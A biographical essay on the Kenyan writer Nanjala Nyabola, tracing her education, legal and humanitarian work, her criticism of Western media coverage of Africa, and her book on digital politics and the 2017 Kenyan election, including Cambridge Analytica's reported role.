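# Nanjala Nyabola: life and work of a Kenyan writer on technology and politics

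## Education and first work in law and humanitarian aid

Nanjala Nyabola is a Kenyan writer, researcher and political analyst who lives in Nairobi. She writes about how digital technology affects politics, especially in Kenya, and is best known abroad for *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018), a book on how the internet changed Kenyan public life. In 2017, when she was finishing the book on a writing fellowship in the United States, the Carey Institute's short profile *H. Nanjala Nyabola* still described her as a specialist in forced migration, a term for both the movement of people driven from home by war, persecution or disaster and the academic field that studies it. By then she had earned four degrees and worked on death-penalty cases in Virginia, with rape victims in Haiti and among miners in Madagascar.

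Her writing assumes some knowledge of the aftermath of Kenya's presidential election of December 2007. The electoral commission declared the incumbent, Mwai Kibaki, the winner over Raila Odinga. Odinga's party rejected the count, and in about two months of violence more than 1,100 people died and hundreds of thousands fled their homes. The political scientist Adrienne LeBas set out to study how people organised Kenya's electoral violence, in a project that Oxford's politics department described in *Adrienne LeBas awarded grant from the John Fell OUP Research Fund* (2008). She argued that the violence had not come from a spontaneous explosion of grievances, while much press coverage treated it as an outburst of ethnic hatred.

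In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people hold and send money by mobile phone without a bank account. Ushahidi, Swahili for "testimony", began in January 2008 as a Kenyan website where volunteers mapped reports of violence that people sent in by text message and online. Both made Kenya famous for innovation, but disputes over elections continued. In 2013 much of the electronic equipment for identifying voters and transmitting results failed, and the Supreme Court upheld Uhuru Kenyatta's narrow win. Kenyatta and his deputy, William Ruto, took office while facing charges at the International Criminal Court over the earlier violence. The New Inquiry's *It Continues Not To End* recounts that poets posted more than 150 poems online while the cases were pending, most of them titled after numbered witnesses. The cases later collapsed. In 2017 the Supreme Court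 annulled Kenyatta's re-election, Odinga boycotted the rerun, and Kenyatta won it.

### Nairobi, Birmingham and Oxford

Nyabola grew up in Nairobi and attended Kianda School, a Catholic girls' school in the city. The only account of her childhood reading is her own. In *Write As Yourself and Write What You Know*, Nyabola (2021) recalled that libraries were for many years the only social space she could enter without an adult. At ten, she walked six kilometres during school holidays to read an encyclopaedia at the main public library. Her school, which she does not name, had turned its old chapel into a library with stained-glass windows, and staff sometimes kept it open late so she could have an hour there alone. She read English classics, starting with an unabridged *The Secret Garden* at seven, and a great deal of popular African fiction. She thinks reading the African fiction made her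 later pan-Africanism, the belief that African peoples share a political cause, almost inevitable.

Nyabola graduated from the University of Birmingham on 11 July 2008 under her full name, Helen Nanjala Nyabola, with a BA in African Studies and Political Science. She also received the Vice-Chancellor's Prize for the best all-round student. The University of Birmingham's *Prize Students Step-up to Receive Awards* (2008) reports that she had mentored other students, taught HIV/AIDS awareness in several countries and helped to build links with Africa for a study of teaching standards in schools in three countries. She had also published a series of articles calling for peace and reconciliation in Kenya. The university does not date the articles, but they were very probably a response to the post-election violence that broke out during her final year. If so, her first known political writing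 dealt with the same crisis she returned to in her first book ten years later. Thomas Diez, a professor in her school, praised her for "linking the pursuit of knowledge with the pursuit of justice and peace".

In 2009 Nyabola went to Harris Manchester College, Oxford, on a Rhodes Scholarship, which funds postgraduate study. She earned master's degrees (MSc) in Forced Migration and African Studies there. *Nanjala Nyabola*, a staff profile from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists both degrees without dates. She most likely studied for them from 2009 to 2011, since she finished a three-year law degree in 2014.

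### Taking Rhodes's money

On 5 May 2010, while Nyabola was at Oxford, *The Guardian* published her essay "Why, as an African, I took a Rhodes scholarship". *The Atlantic* chose it that day as one of its five best columns. The title suggests that she was justifying her decision, which an African recipient might feel she had to do because of the award's history.

Rhodes made his fortune from southern African diamonds, and his company seized much of the land that became Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. He regarded Africans as children and as a subject race, according to The Conversation's *What Cecil John Rhodes said in his will*, and plainly meant his scholars to be white. Alain Locke, a Black American, won a scholarship in 1907, but almost no other Black scholars did until the 1960s, and the first Black South African won one in 1977. For many years the award also went only to unmarried men. Rhodes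 therefore did not intend his scholarships for a Black African woman like Nyabola.

A Nigerian who won the scholarship in 1990 had described the same conflict in the Mail & Guardian's *A most unsavoury rehabilitation* (2006), four years before Nyabola did. An uncle had protested that the award was dripping with blood. The scholar wanted the good education it offered, and reasoned that if a robber baron's money paid for it, some of what he had stolen was going back to Africa. The scholar was still unwilling to honour him, and refused to join the toast to "the Founder" at dinners in Rhodes House, the scholarship's headquarters in Oxford.

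That is a decent argument about money, because Rhodes took wealth from Africans and an African who turns down the scholarship returns none of it to them. It is weaker on prestige, because every later biography of a holder mentions Rhodes's name and lends it some of her own credit, even if she refuses a toast. Nyabola's case is typical, since the Carey Institute and the Berkman Klein Center's *Nanjala Nyabola*, a profile from Harvard's internet research centre, both mention the scholarship among her first credentials.

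### Harvard, Virginia and Haiti

Nyabola next earned a JD, or Juris Doctor, the standard professional law degree in the United States, from Harvard Law School in 2014. The fullest account of those years is the school's *Roadmap*, a page that traces her path for students with similar interests. The page is a flattering portrait of a graduate, but it gives details of her courses and placements and quotes her several times. According to this account, she had already worked with refugees and wanted a legal framework to go with that experience. She also wanted exposure to litigation, which her earlier degrees could not have given her.

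She spent her first summer doing legal research at the Northern Virginia Capital Defender's Office, which represented people facing the death penalty. She called it one of her best professional experiences and said it taught her how hard working conditions are for American public defenders. In her second year she joined the International Human Rights Clinic, where students work on real human rights problems under supervision, and took its disarmament seminar, which dealt with the role of treaties. She also studied evidence and trial advocacy, and took a course on law and social movements that looked at the difficulties marginalised groups face. She helped the Harvard African Law Association organise study tours to Kenya and Senegal.

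Nyabola spent the second summer in Port-au-Prince, funded by the law school and its Human Rights Program, working for the Bureau des Avocats Internationaux, a Haitian public-interest law firm. Leitner Interns' *Summer Internship in Port-au-Prince, Haiti at the Bureau des Avocats Internationaux* (2011), a blog post by another law student who spent a summer there, explains that the firm pursues cases jointly with a US affiliate and cooperates with Haitian human rights groups. Rape was one of the firm's main concerns. After an intensive course in Haitian Creole, Nyabola joined its Rape Accountability and Prevention Project, where she gathered information, helped to plan litigation and worked directly with victims, most of whom were children.

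Harvard gives no calendar years for any of this, but counting back from 2014 puts Nyabola in Virginia in the summer of 2012 and in Haiti in the summer of 2013. In a piece for *National Geographic*, she describes passing the ruined house of the former dictator Jean-Claude Duvalier "months after" his return to Haiti. He returned in January 2011, more than two years before the summer of 2013, so she may have been using "months" loosely.

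Nyabola's own writing also describes her state of mind more fully than Harvard's page does. She opens the Haiti essay in her 2020 collection *Travelling While Black* with her arrival in the heat, frightened, knowing the country only through mainstream American media and expecting chaos after the 2010 earthquake. She would spend some months there as a community organiser. In the *National Geographic* piece, she is walking alone at night with an expensive camera in her bag, against everyone's advice, and notices that she is no longer afraid. She cannot explain the change, but she describes looking at the old wooden "gingerbread" houses and beginning to see a country that was more than hunger, fighting and bad presidents. Her fear had come from other people's descriptions of Haiti, and a few months later she published work on how Western media describe Africa.

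Nyabola told Harvard that her experience in Haiti made her think critically about what an advocate is, and she came to value "stepping back so that the groups that you're advocating for can have their say". She reasons that marginalised groups already know what they want and from whom they want it, so an advocate's task is to put their demands into words as accurately and respectfully as she can, not to work out their interests for them. On this view, lawyers should be wary of their routine practice of choosing the claim that a court is most likely to accept and then shaping the client's story to fit it.

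The rule is also hardest to follow in the work she drew it from. A raped child may not be able to say what she wants from a court, and those around her may disagree about it, yet somebody has to decide whether to bring a case. Nyabola does not address this difficulty in her remark, which is a short reflection on a summer job. The rule works better for organised groups with spokespeople than for individual victims.

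### Geneva and the use of testimony

She went straight from Haiti to Switzerland for a semester at what is now the Geneva Graduate Institute. Many of the agencies that direct humanitarian work are based in Geneva, and she could watch them up close. A course on international law in domestic courts covered how treaties take effect in different countries and helped her understand what she had seen in Port-au-Prince. In another course, on the human rights obligations of non-state actors, she argued with classmates from around the world and concluded that some ideas about law are "very culturally specific". She also studied diplomatic law and state contracts, and improved her French.

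Nyabola almost certainly did not earn a degree from the Geneva Graduate Institute, although its alumni profile, *Nanjala Nyabola*, places her in the "Class of 2014". Harvard describes a semester abroad within the JD, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation lists four degrees for her, none from Geneva.

She stayed in Geneva that winter to write a paper under Deborah Anker, a Harvard professor who specialises in asylum law. The paper proposed a more humanitarian way of deciding who counts as a refugee that would draw on interviews and testimony. Under international law, a refugee is someone outside their own country who cannot or will not rely on its protection, because of a well-founded fear of persecution over race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. People who flee seldom carry proof of such a fear, so, as Urquiza-Haas (2017) explains,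 they must give testimony that officials find credible to get protection. Officials may conclude that a halting or inconsistent story is false when the cause is shock, shame or a poor interpreter.

So testimony was already central to the system Nyabola wanted to reform, and officials already interviewed applicants. Her proposal must have differed in how decision-makers would use what they heard, which Harvard's one-sentence summary does not cover.

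In 2017 she published a chapter on the same problem, "Testimony as Text", in *African Women Under Fire* (paperback 2020), a collection of literary criticism edited by Pauline Ada Uwakweh. The collection's nine essays deal with African women's experience of war, including combat, captivity and rape. An essay on refugee law is unusual in a literary volume, but this one's title presents what a refugee tells an official as a text, which a critic can read for its form and audience. "Performative vulnerability", a phrase from the subtitle, most naturally means that a claimant has to act out helplessness in the way her listener expects. That would be the reverse of the advocacy Nyabola had come to favour in Haiti, in which the speaker sets the terms. The chapter and the Harvard paper share a subject, but there is no record that one grew out of the other.

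### From the law degree to Madagascar

The evidence supports describing Nyabola as legally trained, but not as a licensed lawyer. Her JD does not by itself license her to practise law. In most of the United States, graduates must also pass a bar examination and gain admission, and Kenya has its own requirements. The profiles from Harvard, Geneva, NYU, the Carey Institute and the Berkman Klein Center do not mention her admission to a bar in either country or call her a lawyer. Two call her a "humanitarian advocate", which could mislead readers in Kenya, where "advocate" is the title of a licensed lawyer.

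Nyabola's first job after Harvard was in Madagascar, as an international development fellow with Catholic Relief Services, the overseas aid agency of the US Catholic bishops. A growing number of people in Madagascar live by small-scale mining, much of it unregulated, which affects nearby farmers and fishers as well as the miners. Nyabola organised within the mining population and dealt with government officials and mining companies, aiming to produce a single document that represented everyone's needs. Her French must have been useful, and perhaps so was the Geneva course on contracts between states and companies.

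In Haiti, Nyabola had concluded that an advocate should put one group's demands into words and otherwise keep out of the way. But her post in Madagascar required her to write for miners, officials and companies at once, and their interests were unlikely to match. Even if a mediator reports each side faithfully, the finished text depends on whose needs go in first and whose get trimmed, and the miners had the least power to insist on theirs. Harvard does not record whether the parties ever agreed on a document.

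## Commentary for international outlets and the move to technology, 2010 to 2017

Nyabola was already a published commentator when she took the job in Madagascar. After her 2010 essay on the Rhodes Scholarship, she kept writing opinion pieces while she studied, and wrote more of them after returning to Nairobi. By 2017 her outlets included *Foreign Affairs*, *Foreign Policy*, Al Jazeera, *The Guardian* and the humanitarian news agency IRIN, according to the Carey Institute. She also wrote for African Arguments, a London-based website on African politics, and commented on Kenya for the BBC World Service.

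Several of these pieces dealt with how people hear about Africa as much as with events there. While Ebola was spreading in West Africa, she argued in Al Jazeera (2014) that panic would not help contain the outbreak and that people needed information. Her essay on foreign reporters for the same network had attracted far more attention that January.

### The essay on Western reporting

In December 2013 fighting broke out in South Sudan between soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, and followers of his former deputy Riek Machar, a Nuer. On 31 December a *Guardian* correspondent's analysis of the crisis started an argument on Twitter. Readers elsewhere had liked the article, but well-known South Sudanese users called it a complete misreading. Two days later, in *Why Do Western Media Get Africa Wrong?*, Nyabola (2014) asked whom an outsider should believe. She admitted that she too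 relied on Western media for news of places she had never seen.

Nyabola sided with the South Sudanese. She thought they depended less on the news cycle and remembered that publicity had billed the same correspondent as "the first Western journalist on the scene". She thought the phrase ignored thousands of South Sudanese writers and journalists who were already there. It implied a "hierarchy of knowledge", based largely on race, in which an event becomes properly known once a white reporter has seen it. In her view, this hierarchy also distorts coverage, because journalists look at whether an African event confirms or upsets their audience's beliefs about the continent, and rarely at its own importance. Her main example was ethnicity, which she considered so overused as a way of distinguishing Africa from the West that it no longer explained anything.

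Her argument about language is more unusual. A reporter who speaks only English, or English and Swahili, will look for witnesses who speak them too, which biases the selection from the start. Those witnesses then have to put their accounts into the reporter's language. Nyabola drew on an essay by the Kenyan writer Binyavanga Wainaina about Nairobi, where most people speak three languages as well as Sheng, the city's slang. They use each in a different part of life, such as English in schools and offices and Sheng with friends. In Sheng, "tea" or "soda" can mean a bribe, which a foreigner who knows only the formal language will miss.

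Nyabola thought ethnic names such as "Dinka" or "Kikuyu" sound fixed in English, but people who switch between languages use them flexibly and for a purpose. A witness who blames a tribe may be using its name as shorthand for a mixture of class, ethnicity and power. Her remedy was to ask Africans what they think and have them tell their own stories, though she doubted Western outlets would do it.

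Nyabola's evidence is thin for so broad a charge. She offers a quarrel on Twitter, a line of publicity and some examples from Nairobi, but does not quote the offending article or compare Western and African reports of the same event. Her witnesses are also a biased sample, since South Sudanese people who could argue with *The Guardian* on Twitter had internet access and an education in a country where most adults could not read. Others shared her complaint about ethnicity, however. *International news and the image of Africa* (Bunce, 2014) lists the simplification of ethnicity among the long-standing criticisms of international coverage.

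### Gathara, Wrong and Dersso reply

The blogger TMS Ruge praised the essay on the day it came out. Patrick Gathara, a Kenyan cartoonist and commentator, was less convinced. His response, "If western journalists get Africa wrong, who gets it right?", appeared on 24 January in *The Guardian*, whose correspondent had started the row. In *A New Africa's Media Image?*, the introduction to a collection of essays on the subject, Bunce, Franks and Paterson (2016) report that Gathara argued African reporting on the continent often offers no better analysis than western reporting and is liable to similar errors.

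That is a good objection to Nyabola's remedy, because having African journalists tell the story will not remove the ethnic shorthand if they use it too. But the objection does not excuse the hierarchy, because an outlet that trusts a witness for being Western is making a mistake even when the local witness is also wrong.

Africans were already doing much of the reporting. Bunce and colleagues explain that Western outlets had spent two decades cutting their foreign budgets, and that the big news agencies, AFP, AP and Reuters, had come to rely on local journalists, who find the stories and pass them to regional bureaus. They also quote a 1995 interview with the news agency cameraman Mohammed Amin, who had pressed his London editor to send a crew to Nigeria's 1993 election. The editor preferred to wait and see whether there were dead bodies in the streets of Lagos. Amin had local knowledge but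 not the power to commission the story, which suggests that Nyabola was right about a hierarchy but put too much weight on translation.

The British journalist Michela Wrong wrote the reply that addressed most of Nyabola's case, *In defence of western journalists in Africa*, which African Arguments published on 21 February. Just before Kenya's 2013 election, Wrong had written in *The New York Times* that the word "tribe" carries too many colonial echoes, but reserved the right to use it. Africa Is Country's *The Western Journalist in Africa* (2013) had criticised her for this. Her new article also answered Lucy Hovil, a researcher at a refugee rights organisation who had objected to "reductive" accounts of African wars. Wrong called Nyabola's and Hovil's articles "fine, thought-provoking" and then explained why they had made her impatient.

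Much of her reply is about working conditions. Reporters write in the back of an army jeep, worry about landmines and the satellite connection, and have to send their employers audio and video as well as articles. A 600-word piece on modern Rwanda has to cover the genocide in one paragraph. Wrong's training editor at Reuters used to tell recruits to imagine shouting the news from the back of a departing bus to a friend on the pavement. This loses nuance, which she thinks it is the academics' job to supply. She also trusts readers not to take a label like "ethnic" for the whole truth, since they can guess that Northern Ireland's Troubles were about more than religion.

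This explains why reports are short, but not why a foreigner who speaks neither Dinka nor Nuer should write them, since a South Sudanese reporter would get the same 600 words. The comparison with Northern Ireland is also weak, because British readers could correct a crude label using decades of other news about the Troubles, while most knew very little about South Sudan. Tanja Müller, of Manchester's Global Development Institute, later accepted Wrong's point that a skilled journalist can simplify without being simplistic, but added that commercial pressure favours stories of suffering and horror from Africa.

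Wrong makes a much stronger case on ethnicity. She writes that in December 2013, soldiers loyal to Kiir chose which men to drag out and shoot by asking their names in Dinka, a language foreign to the Nuer. The killers at Rwandan roadblocks in 1994 used identity cards to choose their victims. Ethnicity decided who died in both places, whatever had caused the wars, and a report that left it out would have misled its readers. Nyabola's claim that the term had lost its explanatory value does not hold as she stated it.

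Her idea that ethnic identity is malleable is better supported. Wrong herself says that tensions with many causes take a crude form once demagogic politicians and their propagandists get involved, which is close to what Nyabola meant. The soldiers' question was also a language test, and a reporter who knew only English could have stood beside them without understanding it.

Wrong also raises a practical objection to the remedy, that African newspapers and broadcasters were making no real attempt to fill the space left by cash-strapped Western outlets. But she does not discuss the "first Western journalist" billing that Nyabola started with. The replies therefore weaken Nyabola's account of how reporters go wrong more than her complaint about whose word counts.

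Solomon Dersso, an Ethiopian legal scholar, joined the debate on Al Jazeera on 6 March with "Reporting Africa: In defence of a critical debate". The title reverses Wrong's by defending the debate itself, which Wrong had called almost as obligatory a part of African conflicts as stalemated peace talks. *The Economist*'s Africa blog and a BBC World Service discussion programme also took up the question, so a law student's opinion piece had reached several of the institutions she was criticising.

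### "Kenyans tweet back"

Nyabola had built the 2014 essay around a Twitter row, and in 2016 she wrote about Twitter itself in *Social media and new narratives*, a three-page chapter subtitled "Kenyans tweet back". It appeared in Bunce, Franks and Paterson's edited collection, which also contains a defence of Western journalists by Wrong. The chapter is Nyabola's earliest known publication about digital technology.

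Nyabola discusses the 2013 revival of #SomeoneTellCNN, a hashtag Kenyans used to criticise the American news channel CNN. The campaign began in March 2012, after suspected militants of the Somali group al-Shabaab threw grenades into a Nairobi bus terminus, killing and injuring several people. *Constructing images of Africa* (Ogola, 2015) recounts that CNN introduced its report with the words "Violence in Kenya" over a graphic of the Kenyan flag. Kenyans criticised and parodied the report, the correspondent eventually apologised, and CNN took the video down. When Kenyans revived the hashtag during the 2013 election, CNN seems to have stood by its coverage, according to what looks like an account of the same episode by the Committee to Protect Journalists.

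The campaign gave some reason to be less pessimistic than her Al Jazeera essay. Kenyans on Twitter could publicly answer a report within hours, without waiting for a foreign editor to ask what they thought, and at least once they got a report withdrawn. But they were still responding to stories that others had chosen, and CNN's editors continued to decide what the network covered.

Nothias and Cheruiyot (2018) count Nyabola's chapter among the works that present the campaign against CNN as an example of how digital media empower African audiences. They studied the campaign's most prominent tweets, images and users and reached a more mixed view. In the published version, *A “Hotbed” of Digital Empowerment?*, they agree that CNN's critics challenged old stereotypes and inequalities in global news, but they also found that the critics were recreating an image of Kenya that suited a corporate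 project of nation branding, the marketing of a country to investors and visitors.

Politicians could also use the complaint for their own ends. In May 2013 Uhuru Kenyatta, newly elected and facing charges at the International Criminal Court, urged Kenyan journalists to banish negative images of Africa from the world's media and to spread the news that "Africa is rising". A tweet mocking CNN's carelessness can sound much like a president's request for better publicity, so anyone defending the tweet needs a way to distinguish the two. Nyabola's later book partly provides one by showing, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2018), the same Twitter users attacking the government's version of events as well as the foreign media's.

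### Her own account of the change

In a 2022 interview, *Citizens should know their digital rights*, Nyabola told DW Akademie, the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, how she came to work on digital rights, meaning rights such as privacy and free expression as they apply to digital technology. She traced her interest to 2009, much earlier than her publications suggest. She recalled that people then still believed technology would solve every problem and build "new shiny societies", but she felt that "it was quickly going to get complicated".

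In the same answer she said that she does not understand coding at all and would never call herself a techie, but that she does understand how technology and politics change each other. She rejects the idea that technology is neutral, because its effects depend on people's motives, how they use and experience it, and how it changes the way they see themselves. The CNN hashtag illustrates this, since it gave people with different motives a common complaint.

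Nyabola's recollection that she was already sceptical in 2009 is plausible, because the violence after the 2007 election had given her a reason to doubt that tools like M-Pesa and Ushahidi would fix Kenya's politics. But the only evidence is her own account thirteen years later, and she was studying other fields at the time. She also doesn't name an event or job that led her to work on the subject.

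Her publications suggest that she came to technology more gradually, through media criticism. Her work on refugees, her summer in Haiti and her Al Jazeera essay all dealt with people whose words reach the powerful only through someone else, such as an official, a lawyer or a foreign correspondent. Twitter let some of them speak directly. That would have interested her whatever she thought of technology in 2009, and it explains why she could write about the subject with some authority despite having no technical training.

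### Two fellowships and a manuscript

Nyabola's stated interests still did not include technology when she joined the first class of fellows at Foreign Policy Interrupted. Adweek's *With Inaugural Class of Fellows, FPI Ramps Up Its 'Interruptors'* reports that Elmira Bayrasli and Lauren Bohn founded the organisation in 2014 to get more women experts into foreign policy coverage. Her fellowship must have come before 2017, the year some biographical accounts give. *The FPI Fellowship Program*, the organisation's call for a fourth class of fellows, already listed her in the first class and closed to applications in December 2016.

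Her entry there lists her main interests as conflict and post-crisis reconstruction, especially how to include marginalised people's experiences when rebuilding societies. It also lists eight and a half languages that she speaks "to varying fluency", which may help explain why language mattered so much in her criticism of foreign reporters. The technology specialist in that class was Jen Weedon, who analysed cyber threats for the security company FireEye.

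The call describes a programme that begins with six weekly hours of online media training. Each fellow then works with an editor or producer at a major outlet for one to three months. Earlier fellows had gone to *Foreign Affairs*, *Foreign Policy*, the *Financial Times* and CNN, among others. Nyabola has written for the first three, but there is no record of which editor she worked with or whether the placement led to any of those articles. The founders shared her concern about whose expertise the media trust, but they addressed it by preparing women to work with existing outlets.

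In 2017 Nyabola went to Rensselaerville, in upstate New York, on a Logan Nonfiction fellowship to complete a manuscript on how technology affects politics in Kenya and on African political agency in the digital era. According to the Carey Institute for Global Good's *Logan Nonfiction Program Announces Fall Class of Fellows* (2017), the programme offered fellows meals, lodging, a workspace and professional advice for five to ten weeks on a hundred-acre estate.

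Her project description on the Carey Institute's site mentions the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, which had made technology's influence on voting a pressing subject in Britain and the United States. Nyabola wanted to challenge the assumption that such trends affect only the West. She planned to use case studies to find moments when online action had changed what people did offline. Such an effect is harder to show than anything in "Kenyans tweet back", because a protest may follow a hashtag without being caused by it.

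The programme took two classes of twenty that year, and neither announcement names her. The Altamont Enterprise's *Carey Center welcomes 20 new fellows in February* covers the spring class, which ran until April. If Nyabola was in that class, she left before the August election and must have written about the vote afterwards, since her book, *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics*, follows Kenya's online politics through 2017. The autumn class, which included someone reporting from Kenya, began on 15 October. If she was in that one, she was probably in New York State on 26 October, the day of the rerun, when the BBC World Service broadcast a programme with her on Odinga's boycott.

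## The books, 2018 to 2022

In 2018, Zed Books in London published *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics*, the manuscript Nyabola had worked on in New York State. Her doubts are plain from the contents page, where she called the middle part "Digital Democracy?" and the last part "History not learned from".

In *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics*, a 2019 interview at Britain's Institute of Development Studies, Nyabola said the book is about "a collision" between two faces of Kenya. The digital face is the one foreigners know. By her figures, mobile money transactions in 2016 equalled a third of the country's GDP, and she said both main parties spent "obscene amounts of money" on internet campaigning in 2013. The other face, which she calls analogue politics, is the older order of corruption, manipulated elections and guarded power. The people who run it resist change because they profit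 from it. Each side wins for a while and then the other adapts, so more technology does not fix a society's politics.

Her main evidence is the 2017 election. She concludes that "Kenya's big digital election was an enormous flop". Kenya had computerised its elections after the violence of 2007, hoping that technology would restore the trust that politicians had lost. Nyabola reports that the electoral commission had 40,883 tablets for identifying voters, along with a system for transmitting results. During the August count, she watched the transmitted number of rejected ballots climb to 400,454. The commission later disowned the transmitted figures before the Supreme Court, calling them "statistics", and its verified total of rejected ballots was 81,000. In the October rerun it did not use results from the tablets, though it did put copies of the tally forms online.

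The gap between the two totals shows that the public display was worthless as a check on the count, though it does not prove that anyone changed the winner. Priyanka deSouza recounts in her review for LSE that Kenyans on Twitter had meanwhile photographed results at polling stations to compare with the broadcast ones. Their phones were a better safeguard than the commission's expensive system. But only the court could annul the election, which supports Nyabola's point that technology cannot make up for officials' intentions.

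### What the press left out

Nyabola attributes the energy of Kenyan social media to the weakness of the country's newspapers and broadcasters. She told IDS that the internet has "a surrogate function in every society", providing whatever that society lacks. People might use it for networking in one country and for political resistance in another. In Kenya it became a place for public debate because the traditional media had retreated from that role.

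She described the retreat in *Social media is not a substitute for traditional media* (2019), an interview with DW Akademie. The government is the biggest advertiser in Kenyan media and withdraws its advertising when a story is too critical, so editors censor themselves. Three prominent journalists lost their jobs in 2016, and one of them, Denis Galava, said on record that the order had come from the president's office.

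In Good Authority's *'Digital Democracy' delivers a powerful read on politics and social media*, the political scientist Kim Yi Dionne retells how Kenyans used social media in response to two terrorist attacks. During the attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre in 2013, Kenyans used Twitter to coordinate emergency services. After the attack on Garissa University in 2015, they disputed the government's explanation for its slow response. An Instagram photograph went viral because it showed the helicopter that the police should have had, which was flying an official's daughter to a resort city.

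The surrogate idea is hard to test as a general law. Almost anything people do online can count as something they were missing elsewhere, and Nyabola does not compare Kenya with a country that has a freer press to see whether the internet there is less lively. But the idea is persuasive as an account of Kenya, because she can say what was missing and who removed it. She also recognises a limit to it, telling DW Akademie that investigative reporting needs money and space and that "Facebook cannot run a newsroom".

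### Radio before WhatsApp

Social media can also replace the press for the worse, and Nyabola thinks Kenyans had already seen this happen with radio. In the years before the 2007 election, she told IDS, the country went from one national broadcaster in English and Kiswahili to 178 stations in many languages. The regulator could not listen to them all. Some broadcast hate speech for years, and the International Criminal Court charged a radio presenter over the violence that followed the election, in one of the cases that later collapsed.

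Nyabola traces the problem to advertising. A station sells things by convincing its listeners that they have qualities other ethnic groups lack. Those listeners hear from people who already agree with them, and people who don't speak the language don't hear enough to object. She saw the same pattern in 2017 on WhatsApp and Facebook, where people shared unverified stories within closed circles.

The comparison is useful because it shows that information silos can form without an algorithm. It is limited, though, because a radio station has an owner, a licence and a frequency, and anyone who knows the language can record its broadcasts, while a WhatsApp group is invisible to outsiders. Nyabola recognises this difference and calls apps like WhatsApp "dark social". She also said she would have liked more space for radio in the book, and deSouza independently asked for a fuller treatment of local-language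 media.

### Targeted messages in 2017

Campaigns can also pay to choose who sees a message. "The Real Raila" was an anonymous campaign of videos, Facebook pages and WhatsApp memes warning that Kenya would fall into anarchy if Raila Odinga won. Nyabola says that only people who met certain criteria received it. *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death*, her 2018 article for the American magazine *The Nation*, describes a highly educated friend who feared that Odinga meant to massacre her ethnic group. The friend's fear came entirely from things she had seen online. Nyabola had seen none of them until she went looking as a researcher. She argues that voters cannot debate each other if they do not share the same information.

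Many people suspected Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump and was now working for Uhuru Kenyatta. The charity Privacy International traced the videos to another company, Harris Media of Texas. According to its *Further questions on Cambridge Analytica's involvement in the 2017 Kenyan Elections*, Harris Media targeted them through Google's advertising system, so a search for "Kenyan election date" could bring up an attack on Odinga above the ordinary results. This kind of targeting uses what people type and needs no profile of their personality or ethnic group.

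The political scientists Gabrielle Lynch and Nic Cheeseman and the historian Justin Willis tested the claim about Facebook. Before the election, they set up several profiles with different backgrounds and recorded the political material each one received. In The Conversation's *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa*, they report that every profile received the same negative line, with no sign of different messages for different voters. They add that most Kenyans were not on Facebook and got their news from the radio. Scaremongering was not new either. In 2007, Odinga's rivals had circulated flyers showing his head on the body of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin.

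In *Cambridge Analytica, African elections, Western double standards*, Vito Laterza called their arguments weak and was surprised that experts on African politics would treat such worrying evidence as business as usual. The Facebook test used invented profiles, so it would have missed anything a campaign sent to a list of real people. Some Kenyans did get WhatsApp messages that named their constituency and polling station, details held in the electoral commission's voter register. Privacy International could not establish who had obtained the data. Nyabola's description of selective messaging is therefore plausible for WhatsApp but poorly supported for Facebook. She concedes the point about reach in *The Nation*, writing that only 5 million Kenyans were on Facebook, compared with more than 19 million registered voters, and that this may have prevented something worse.

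### Were the tactics "first tested" in Africa?

Nyabola told IDS that the tactics Cambridge Analytica used in the Brexit vote and the US election "were first tested in Kenya and in Nigeria and in South Africa". She gave this as a reason to pay attention to African elections, but insisted that they also matter in their own right.

Part of the chronology supports her. Cambridge Analytica worked for Kenyatta in 2013, three years before Trump's election. The BBC's Bright (2017) reported in *After Trump, "big data" firm Cambridge Analytica is now working in Kenya* that the firm said it had combined 47,000 interviews with online data and built a strategy on voters' need for jobs and fear of tribal violence. In Nigeria in 2015, the firm promoted frightening advertisements about the challenger, Muhammadu Buhari, who won anyway.

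But the method that made the firm notorious came later. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, examined 700 terabytes of seized material and told Parliament that Cambridge Analytica's parent company signed its contract for Facebook-derived data in June 2014, fifteen months after Kenya's 2013 election (ICO, 2020). The data it received concerned American voters, so the firm could not have tested that data on Kenyans in 2013. The regulator also found that the firm took no part in the Brexit campaign beyond some initial enquiries, so it could not have used tactics from Africa there. Most of its methods were common and used freely available software.

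The regulator did not investigate Kenya, so its findings do not establish what the firm did there. Brian Ekdale and Melissa Tully adopt Nyabola's view in the title of their article, *African Elections as a Testing Ground*, but they studied newspaper coverage of the scandal. In their summary for The Conversation, *How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica*, they acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the firm did in either Kenyan campaign. The evidence supports the smaller claim that a company later famous for its work on Trump's campaign had already practised on African voters, using surveys and appeals to fear. Nyabola came closer to this claim in her 2018 article, where she wrote that the firm could use elsewhere the skills it had honed in Nigeria.

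### The $6 million fee

The vice-chairman of Kenyatta's Jubilee Party admitted that it bought "branding" for 2017 from SCL, a Cambridge Analytica affiliate, according to Africanews' *Kenya's ruling party says it hired Cambridge Analytica affiliate for branding* (2018). The size of the fee is less certain. Nyabola put it at $6 million, crediting the figure to Privacy International in 2018 and to "local reports" in 2019. The same figure had appeared in June 2017 in a text on the mailing list of KICTANet (2017), a Kenyan technology policy network, as a "reported" sum for three months' work.

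Alexandra Phillips, a British contractor who wrote speeches for Kenyatta, gave the same total in an interview recorded that year, though she may have picked it up from the press. She said the work was so secret that she was to tell anyone who asked that she was an air hostess. Daily Nation's *Agent in Jubilee's 2017 Jubilee poll victory opens up* reports that she put the contract at £300,000 a month. At that price and 2017 exchange rates, the contract would reach $6 million in about fifteen months.

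Leaked documents give lower figures. The News' *Data leaks* gives a budget of $3.9 million in the first version of the 2017 proposal. Sunday Nation's *How Jubilee reaped poll wins from ties with Cambridge Analytica* (2020) describes a proposal for 328 million shillings, or roughly $3.3 million. Both figures come from proposals, so the final bill could have been larger. The fee was almost certainly in the millions of dollars, but $6 million is still an estimate.

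Nyabola got one detail wrong when she agreed with the IDS interviewer that the money had bought ten days' work. Kenyan newspapers had reported the firm's hiring in May and its presence at party headquarters in June, before the August vote.

### We Are 52%

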